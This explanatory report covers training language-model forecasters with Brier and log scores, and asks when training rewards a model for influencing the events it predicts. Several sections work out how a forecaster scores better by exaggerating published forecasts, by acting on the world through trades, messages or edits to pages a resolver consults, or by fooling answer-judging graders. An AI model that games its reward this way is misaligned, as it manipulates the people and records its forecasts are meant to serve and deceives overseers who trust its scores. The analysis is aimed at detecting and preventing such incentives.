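# Training language-model forecasters on real-world outcomes, and whether it rewards them for influencing events

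## How forecasts are scored, and when a forecaster gains by changing the outcome

A forecasting question, such as "Will the European Central Bank cut its deposit rate by 30 June?", asks about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer. A forecaster replies with a probability. After the deadline, a resolver, which may be a person, a program or a data source, settles the question as yes or no, a step called resolution. A formula then turns the probability and the answer into a score.

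The US Weather Bureau was scoring experimental rain forecasts in this way by 1950. Since 2024, researchers and companies have done the same with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, using the scores both to grade the models and to train them. AI forecasters now compete with top humans in tournaments, and some trade on prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay out if a given event happens.

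The standard theory of scoring assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event. This assumption is safe for forecasts of rain, but less safe for forecasts about a bank, an election or a share price, because people read them and act on them. It is even less safe when the forecaster is a language model that can send emails or place trades while it works on a question. Such a model can improve its score by predicting better or by making the predicted outcome more likely. Outcome influence means any effect of a forecaster's output or actions on the event that decides its score, or on how the resolver records that event.

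### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

A common formula for scoring forecasts on yes-or-no questions goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that forecasters were tempted to game the scoring system, since it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He wrote that a satisfactory scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

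Brier's solution was to square the gap between forecast and outcome. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. The usual yes-or-no version runs from 0 to 1.)

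Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and hedging down to 50% also gives 0.25. A report of 100% gives 0.30. In general, if the event's chance is q, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Reporting p = q makes (p − q)² zero. The remaining term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't reduce it if it can't influence q.

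Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. If the score were the unsquared gap between p and y, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 70%, but only 0.30 from reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With the sign reversed to make it a loss, a 90% forecast scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not, while a 100% forecast has an infinite loss if the event does not happen.

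Calibration is the agreement, across many forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that about 30% of the events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 will not happen. Brier published an early check of calibration on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

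Calibration alone is a weak standard. In a ten-forecast example of Brier's, it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% each time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The forecasts in the example partly distinguished wet occasions from dry ones and scored better, at about 0.095.

### How the score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. In forecasting, one attempt, called a rollout, is everything the model does on a question, including its searches, its reasoning and the final probability. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes rewards based on outcomes as the most direct method, and the negative Brier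 score as one such reward. The minus sign simply makes better forecasts score higher. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that statisticians disagree about whether a high score should be good or bad.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model looked up its own evidence, with filters to exclude anything published after each question's cutoff. The training method, GRPO, compares several rollouts on the same question and reinforces the better ones. On 265 test questions, the trained model had an error of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. So small a gap on so few questions is best read as a tie, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

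The signal is noisy because each question yields a single outcome. If an event has a 70% chance of happening but doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 40% will outscore one who honestly said 70%. Xu and colleagues warn that one outcome can reward luck in this way. The luck averages out over thousands of questions.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes a different problem that comes from too much training. Forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%, probably because the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. A model that recognises a question and has memorised its answer has no reason to give an intermediate probability. Extreme forecasts alone are therefore poor evidence that a forecaster has influenced the outcome.

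The reward in such a system depends only on the forecast probability, p, and the outcome, y. The model therefore gets the same reward for a low error whether it read the evidence well or influenced the event.

### When the forecast itself moves the event

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry that forecasts can change outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still match it.

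Machine-learning researchers have studied the problem since 2020 under the name performative prediction. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs an act rather than describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of predictions that become less accurate or more accurate because people act on them. A navigation system that names the fastest route can send enough drivers down it to jam it. A bank whose model rates a customer as likely to default may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank's prediction is a self-fulfilling forecast, one that comes true partly because somebody made it known.

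A made-up case with numbers is enough to break the argument for honesty. Let the question be whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and suppose that confident forecasts attract donors. When a forecast p appears, the campaign's chance of success becomes

q = 0.5 + 0.3p.

A published forecast of 0% leaves the campaign with a 50% chance of success, and a forecast of 100% raises that chance to 80%. To be accurate after publication, a forecast p must satisfy p = 0.5 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. This is the self-consistent forecast. When it is published, the campaign succeeds 71.4% of the time, and the expected Brier score is 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.204.

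A better score is available. Because q now depends on p, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.7p + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

| Published forecast p | Resulting chance q | Cost of misreporting, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 0.875 | 0.763 | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
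| 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

A forecaster who publishes 87.5% is wrong by 11 percentage points, since the campaign then succeeds only 76% of the time, but scores better than one who publishes the honest forecast of 71.4%. The exaggeration worsens the score by 0.013, but it also attracts donors, which makes the result easier to predict and improves the score by 0.023. Even a forecast of 100%, after which the campaign still fails one time in five, scores better than the honest one. In performative prediction, 71.4% is called the stable forecast and 87.5% the optimal one, where "optimal" refers only to the score.

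Changing the scoring formula does not remove the problem. Under the log score, the best report in the same example is about 0.81, and the campaign then succeeds 74% of the time. The exaggeration is smaller because the log score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper rule has cases like this one.

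Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent and have expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster that was limited to honest forecasts and picked among these three by score would avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its collapse. Without that limit, the best-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a run, which has an expected score of 0.054 and leads to a run about 95% of the time.

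### What a push is worth

Both of these examples depend on response curves that somebody made up. The value of a small push on the event does not, and it takes two lines to derive. Hold the report fixed at p and let the event's chance q vary. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Raising q changes the expected score by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p per unit. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who reported p gains 2p − 1 per unit increase in q.

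If a forecaster reports 90%, raising the event's true probability by one percentage point lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.008. At a report of 60%, it lowers the loss by 0.002. At 50%, it makes no difference, because the loss is 0.25 whatever happens. Below 50%, the forecaster gains by making the event less likely. The gain from influence is therefore largest for confident forecasts, whether they are close to 0% or 100%. Under the log score, raising the true probability by one percentage point lowers the expected loss by 0.01 × ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the reported probability. This reduction is about 0.022 at 90% and 0.046 at 99%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%.

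The same quantity accounts for the 0.875 in the fundraising case. If each unit of p moves the event's chance q by b, the forecaster gains by exaggerating until the gap p − q reaches b(2p − 1)/2. With b = 0.3 and p = 0.875, the gap is 0.1125, the 11 points of error already noted. Weaker influence distorts the forecast less. If b were 0.1 and the self-consistent forecast were still 71.4%, the gap would shrink to 2.4 points. Where publication makes an event less likely, as with the jammed road, b is negative, and a forecaster above 50% scores best by reporting slightly too low a probability.

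A forecaster that can act does better by changing an event's chance and then truthfully reporting the new chance than by exaggerating. If an event has a 70% chance, leaving it alone and reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, where lower is better. Raising the chance to 95% and reporting 95% gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a quarter as much. When the forecaster can revise its report, a push this large helps even more on uncertain questions. Moving an event from 50% to 95% lowers the expected score by 0.2025, compared with 0.1625 when starting from 70%.

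This forecaster would also pass any check of its calibration, because its 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time, so good calibration is no evidence against influence. Perdomo shows formally that a predictor can shape outcomes so that they look like draws from its own forecasts. An observer who sees only the forecasts and outcomes may conclude that the predictor has no influence and is just very good at predicting.

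### Three conditions for influence to pay

Whether a particular system rewards influence depends on three conditions, and all of them have to hold:

- a causal path runs from the forecaster to the outcome;
- scoring happens after that path has operated;
- the training or selection process credits the influence.

A forecast can itself affect the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a predictive model as an intervention, like a drug or a price change, and cites the property site Zillow, whose predictions of house prices affect what houses sell for. A forecast that goes straight into a log file has no readers, so it cannot affect the outcome in this way. But a model working on a question may also influence the outcome through its actions, such as sending a message, placing a trade, or editing a page that the resolver will later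 consult. The page matters as much as the event, since y is whatever the resolver writes down. Xu and colleagues single out markets as a place where published forecasts can influence outcomes, though existing evaluations have not yet established any such effect, according to them.

In replay training, the questions have already resolved when the model makes its forecasts, as with the Polymarket questions that Afifi and colleagues used, so the forecasts cannot change the outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on historical data may well learn to predict without learning to influence outcomes, because influence brings no advantage on events that are already over. In live training, the model forecasts before the event happens and is updated on the result afterwards. If a forecast can influence the event, it has time to do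 so before it is scored.

The need for credit is less obvious, and two training methods that look alike can differ in whether they credit a forecaster for its effect on the outcome. Either method could be used to train a forecaster live on the fundraising campaign. The first treats the outcome y as a fixed number and moves p slightly towards it. Over many rounds, the updates move p towards q on average, and they average to zero only where p equals q, at 0.714. Treutlein and Hudson show that this kind of update leads to self-consistent forecasts, because it ignores how y would have differed under another forecast. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, sample different forecasts and reinforce those that scored well. Forecasts near 0.875 score best on average, so training moves the model towards that value.

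Even a policy-gradient method can reward a forecaster for influencing an outcome only if it compares rollouts that influenced the outcome with rollouts that didn't. If all the rollouts on a question are scored against one shared outcome, a rollout that shifted the outcome also shifted it for the others, so it gets no extra credit for the shift. Whether training rewards influence therefore depends heavily on details of the pipeline that its builders may have chosen because of cost.

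Selecting forecasters by score can reward them for influencing outcomes even when the training step does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a toy task in which a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. The task has a loophole: predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which lowers later errors. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit it. The researchers then trained a population of learners and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In some runs, learners now exploited the loophole at high rates, although the error measure was the same. A developer who runs several forecasters on live questions and keeps whichever scored best is applying a crude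 version of the same selection.

Even if training rewards a model for influencing events, the model may not learn to seek influence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, meaning that the behaviour would raise the score, and a learner pursuing it. A model may never discover how to influence events, or ordinary forecasting may be an easier way to improve its score. Conversely, Treutlein and Hudson caution that a model trained under the right incentives may still pursue some other objective when given new questions. Analysing a pipeline can establish what it would reward, but finding out what the model has learned requires observing the model.

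## Training on questions that have already resolved

Training a forecaster on open questions is slow. A forecast about an election six months away can't be scored for six months, and a training run needs thousands of scores. Many builders therefore use replay training, in which they hide everything that appeared after some past date and ask the model for a forecast as of that date. This works because a language model's knowledge ends where its training text ends. A model whose training text ends in mid-2024, for example, doesn't know who won the US election that November.

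Early work used the known outcomes only to select good examples. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues had a model reason about resolved questions several times, then trained it to imitate the reasoning that led to better Brier scores than the prediction market's (recounted in Chandak, Goel and colleagues, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). Another method, Direct Preference Optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better response in each pair more likely. Both methods learn from a fixed collection of responses, whereas reinforcement learning scores new forecasts that the model makes throughout training.

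### A small model and 110,000 questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran an early and well-documented test of this approach in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and, for each one, drew a random date between its opening and its scheduled close. The model received the question and news headlines from before that date, and could not look up anything else. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible reward. For a second set of runs, the team added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles.

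The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, small for the time, and a typical run took about three days on eight graphics processors. It was trained on each question once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues call this online training, but "online" refers only to the order, since every event was over before training began. They avoided a second pass because a model that has already been trained on a question's answer can recall it instead of forecasting.

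The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions, such as "Will Apple launch an iPhone SE on February 19?" The best system combined seven forecasts per question and had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 0.202. The Polymarket price at the same moment scored 0.151. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. The trained model's lead over o1 was small but statistically significant. A second trained version scored 0.192, which was not significantly different from o1's score. Neither version's score was close to the market's, although simulated bets based on their forecasts made a profit.

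### How GRPO works, and why one step distorts the score

GRPO, the method behind most of these systems, handles each question in five steps:

1. The model makes several rollouts on the question. Turtel and colleagues used four.
2. A program scores each final probability against the known outcome.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
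4. In the standard version, it then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary.
5. An update makes the text of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the text of the others less likely, within limits on how far the model can move at once.

The fourth step keeps the size of the updates steady from one question to the next, but in forecasting it also removes the incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and four rollouts give forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the reward for a confident forecast that proves right about 18 times, but enlarges the penalty for one that proves wrong only about six times.

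| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage at a true chance of 70% | The same average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage. With it, training favours 90% and slightly discourages 70%.

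Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *AlphaBet*. With large groups, the division has the same effect as replacing the true chance of each outcome with a distorted one, in which each outcome counts in inverse proportion to the spread of rewards it produces. For a yes-or-no question with rollouts clustered around a forecast p, the spread is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it does not. If the true chance is q, training then pulls the model towards a target t given by

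t/(1 − t) = [q/(1 − q)] × [p/(1 − p)].

A model that correctly forecasts 70% has a target of 84%. When its forecast reaches 84%, the target has moved to 93%, and it keeps moving towards certainty. The target stops moving only if the true chance is exactly 50%. The log score gives the same formula, so switching from one proper score to the other does not help.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this drift in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They built 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model on 10,000 examples. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the highest available value when the true rate was above 50% and to the lowest when it was below. The calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained a language model to predict the results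 of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

Accuracy, meaning how often the favoured answer is right, hardly changed in either experiment, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the fault. Ye and colleagues also found, in a much larger model, that the division worsened both the Brier and the log score but left accuracy about the same. They show that with three or more possible answers, the distortion can flatten a forecast instead of sharpening it.

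In the Polymarket experiment, standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model described the chance of Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" 20 times at a press conference as "almost zero" and answered 0.000. Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. For the larger dataset, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. Extreme forecasts then made up 13.1% of the total, and gibberish became rarer but did not disappear.

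The distortion would also increase the reward for influencing events if such a model later trained on open questions, because a confident forecaster gains more from influence. Raising an event's true probability by one percentage point improves the expected Brier score by 0.004 at a forecast of 70%, and by 0.0098 at 99%.

### Three later systems

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?". Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and Mantic describe the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published in March 2026 by Thinking Machines, whose training service they used. Before training, research agents gathered evidence on every question and stored it as a fixed prompt. The model then gave several scenarios for when the event might occur, each with a weight and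 a probability distribution over dates, and software used these to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score, because the log score made training less stable.

Training raised the score of Mantic's model from 38.6 to 45.8 on a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, putting it slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The score is a rescaled log score on which forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The model's typical forecast for the outcome that occurred rose from about 65% to 69%. Without the stored research and the scenario tools, training added only 3 points.

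Chandak and colleagues built OpenForecaster, which answers open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister in July 2025. One language model wrote three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. Another model checked them, chose the best one per article and removed hints of the answer, which left about 52,000 questions. OpenForecaster, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, names an answer and gives its confidence, c, that the answer is right.

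When trained with a Brier-type reward alone, this model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence about 40% of the time. That reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, therefore averages 0.01, only slightly more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raises the guess's average to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the bonus does not depend on c, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating the actual chance that its answer is right.

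On 302 held-out questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model. When Ye and colleagues later applied the same training method to another model, GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. These scores add up the error over every possible answer, so they run higher than Brier scores for yes-or-no questions. They suggest that training on ready-made evidence gave the model no practice at gathering its own. Ye and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the result fits Mantic's finding that the evidence in the prompt matters a great deal.

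In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. One language model wrote each question using only news from before a cutoff date, and another resolved it using later news. On 293 Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. On 500 questions generated like the training set, it improved from 0.243 to 0.198. The untrained model had done barely better than answering 50% to every question, so it had a lot of room to improve. The trained model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the two tests.

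| System | Starting model | Training questions | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket experiment | 14-billion-parameter Qwen | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Brier | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 generated | Brier | Metaculus points from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| OpenForecaster | Qwen3-8B | about 52,000 generated, 2,000 from Metaculus | accuracy plus Brier | better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b |
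| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | log | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 |

The systems were tested on different questions, so the results in the last column can't be used to rank them. The three later systems leave out the division by the standard deviation.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scores as rewards by training gpt-oss-120b with each on the same 7,076 questions. Training on the Brier score lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.1648, and training on the log score lowered it almost as much, to 0.1653. The log score produced better calibration, with an error of 0.043 against 0.057 for the Brier score. Most of the rewards had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

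In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) addressed the noise in single outcomes. They trained a model to give win probabilities during American football games and found that rewarding it based on who won damaged its reasoning. When they instead based the reward on the historical win rate of teams in similar situations, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. This reward does not depend on how the current game ends, so influencing the game would not increase it, even if the model were forecasting live.

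Afifi and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, let the model search for its own evidence during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on events that have not yet happened.

### Why influence earns nothing on a resolved question

In replay training, the outcome y of each question is already recorded when the rollout begins, so nothing the model writes can change it. The reward −(p − y)² therefore depends on the rollout only through its final probability, p. Two rollouts on the same question that both end at 80% get the same reward, so training does not favor one that also contains an argument meant to persuade readers to bring the event about.

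This holds for any training method. With GRPO, a model would learn to exaggerate if it trained live on the fundraising campaign whose chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3p when someone publishes a forecast p. Suppose instead that it trains on records of finished campaigns of this kind, where human forecasters had published 50% each time. Those campaigns succeeded 65% of the time, so the model does best by forecasting 65%. Forecasting 87.5%, which scores best in the live case, would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.051, because its forecast can no longer affect the donors' decisions. For the same reason, a developer who tests several models on old questions and keeps the best one cannot be rewarding any of them for changing the answers.

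The argument holds only if the outcome comes before the rollout that training reinforces. A developer could save a deployed model's forecasts, wait for the events, and then train the model to imitate its best-scoring rollouts. All the questions would have resolved before training, but the rollouts would predate the outcomes, so the best-scoring ones could include forecasts that had helped cause the outcomes they predicted. To avoid this, the developer has to discard the old rollouts and have the model forecast the questions again.

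Some parts of the reward can still be manipulated. OpenForecaster's training uses a small language model to judge whether a free-text answer such as "Geoffrey Hinton" matches the recorded one. In manual checks, these judgments were at least 95% accurate, but odd wording might earn undeserved credit in a few percent of cases. The gibberish penalties in the Polymarket experiment also depend on a program that evaluates the model's text. A model could learn to fool these graders, but doing so would not change the event or the recorded answer.

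Using one of these rewards on live questions could create a strong incentive to influence outcomes, which would not show up in replay training. OpenForecaster, for example, adds one point to a Brier-type reward when the answer is correct. If the answer and its stated confidence c stay fixed, making the answer one percentage point more likely to come true increases the expected reward by 0.01 × 2c without the extra point and by 0.01 × (1 + 2c) with it. At 10% confidence, the increase is 0.002 without the extra point and 0.012 with it, which is six times as large. This difference is harmless on resolved questions because no rollout can change their outcomes.

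### When the answer leaks into the question

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. It is the reverse of influence, because the outcome affects the forecast. Leakage does not reward a model for changing events, but it can make a forecaster look far better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways it happens.

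Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher gives a model that question in 2025 as one that has already resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early in this way. To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues restricted their Polymarket test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

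Questions written from news reports have a related weakness, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. *Future-as-Label* avoids the problem by writing questions only from earlier news, whereas OpenForecaster's questions come from the articles that report the answers.

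Search engines can also return information from after a question's cutoff date, even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of the questions, at least one result contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. For example, a missile-tracking page first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. On 93 questions with leaked answers, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it saw only clean pages and 0.108 when it saw the leaky ones (lower is better). The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaked answers.

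The model's memory is another source of leakage, since developers' stated cutoff dates are only approximate. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes to measure how much testing a model on events from before its training cutoff understates its true forecasting error.

Leakage can inflate a model's score, and during training it can also make the model a worse forecaster. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their wording. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to spot giveaways instead of weighing evidence. Training on 30,000 questions with the giveaways removed improved its forecasts, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more.

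Training also causes leakage, since each update teaches the model something about the events it has just forecast. The Polymarket experiment guarded against this by starting the test period after the last training question had resolved. The other systems separate training from testing less strictly. In *Future-as-Label*, the last training forecasts date from 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts start on 1 February, but some questions take weeks to resolve, so some training questions may have resolved during the test period. Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, months after its test tournament in the second quarter of that year. Mantic kept the test questions out of training but reports no separation by date, so part of its 7-point gain could come from knowledge of later events.

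Leakage also makes influence harder to detect. One test for influence is whether a forecaster does better on live questions than on old ones, where influence is impossible. Leakage can hide this difference by inflating the forecaster's score on the old questions.

### Using the trained model on open questions

Once a model trained on resolved questions starts forecasting open ones, people may act on its forecasts. *Future-as-Label* describes real-world outcomes as "independent of the model". That is true for archived questions, because their outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts, but for a published forecast it assumes that readers won't act in ways that change the outcome. All four teams tested their models on resolved questions, so their results cannot show what the models would do when a forecast can affect the outcome.

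Treutlein and Hudson analyse in theory what happens when a model that learned to predict from data it could not affect makes a forecast that can influence the world. If the model understands that influence, each forecast it considers changes what it should expect, which in turn changes the forecast. They show that this process can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. For the fundraising campaign, that would be 71.4%, with no exaggeration. The bank-run example is more worrying because it has three self-consistent forecasts. Replay training never taught the model to prefer one of them, so its choice would depend on whatever habits of reasoning it had picked up. Replay training also never penalised influence, so if the model had acquired a tendency to seek influence elsewhere, that tendency could survive.

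A simpler model might ignore its own influence. In the fundraising example, it would publish the 65% it learned from the records, and the campaigns would then succeed 69.5% of the time. The forecast would be 4.5 percentage points too low, but not because the model was trying to influence the outcome.

That 65% depended on the forecasts that people had published at the time. Polymarket prices are public while an event is undecided, so they may have influenced some of the outcomes in a training set. Replay training doesn't reward the model for that influence, but the model learns from the outcomes it affected. If the human forecasters had published 100% for every campaign, 80% of the campaigns would have succeeded and the model would learn to forecast 80%. If that forecast were then published in place of the human ones, it would attract fewer donors, and the success rate would fall to 74%.

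## Training forecasters to search: the archived web in training, the live web in use

Most of the forecasters described so far read evidence collected for them, such as a list of headlines or a research summary, which limits how good they can become. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 512 of Polymarket's busiest questions, each with a short news summary written by another language model. The smallest model began well behind the others, but all three ended at about the same level. Errors in the summaries led to errors in the forecasts. When one summary misreported that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down, the model answered 100% while the market price stood below 1%. Levy concluded that a lack of information was holding the models back.

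The obvious remedy is to let the model do its own research during training. The model then sends search queries, opens pages and runs programs before it answers, and on the live web some of these actions have effects.

Levy had tried this earlier without success. The models could make up to five lookups per question, which returned Wikipedia articles as they stood before the question's date, and they were rewarded based on how the question had resolved. They learned to answer 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes and tested that explanation on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the true number. In another, it compared the answer with the result of a biased coin flip. If the true number was 60, for example, the result was 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the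 model trained on true numbers got about 75% right. The one trained on coin flips got about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for neat formatting.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and wrote that this weakens the thesis's results on training from outcomes. But the division usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it does not obviously explain why they retreated to 50%. The small number of examples seems a more likely cause, since later systems learned from a few thousand outcomes.

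The thesis's more successful runs used open questions but did not reward influence. Levy rewarded the models for matching the market price recorded when the summary was written, before any rollout began, so nothing they did could change it.

### AlphaBet: searching a closed archive

Ye and colleagues dealt with leakage by having their system, AlphaBet, search a fixed collection of old news instead of the live web. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, which holds 18.8 million articles from a public news archive covering March 2025 to May 2026.

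The model has three tools. One searches for articles dated no later than the forecast date, another opens an article from the results after checking its date again, and the third runs short Python programs on a machine with no network connection. The model can make up to 200 tool calls per forecast, but none of them reaches anything outside the system. It loses up to half a point of reward for calling tools that don't exist. If half its calls are to such tools, for example, it loses 0.25. The penalty is meant to keep the output readable by software, but it would also discourage a model from trying to call, say, an email tool.

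AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates. The number of dates is roughly the square root of the number of eligible days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten, so an event with 36 eligible days gets six. Each forecast gets its own score against the event's final outcome. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. The model made 16 rollouts on each task, and GRPO compared them only with one another, so it never compared an early forecast with a later one that had more news to draw on.

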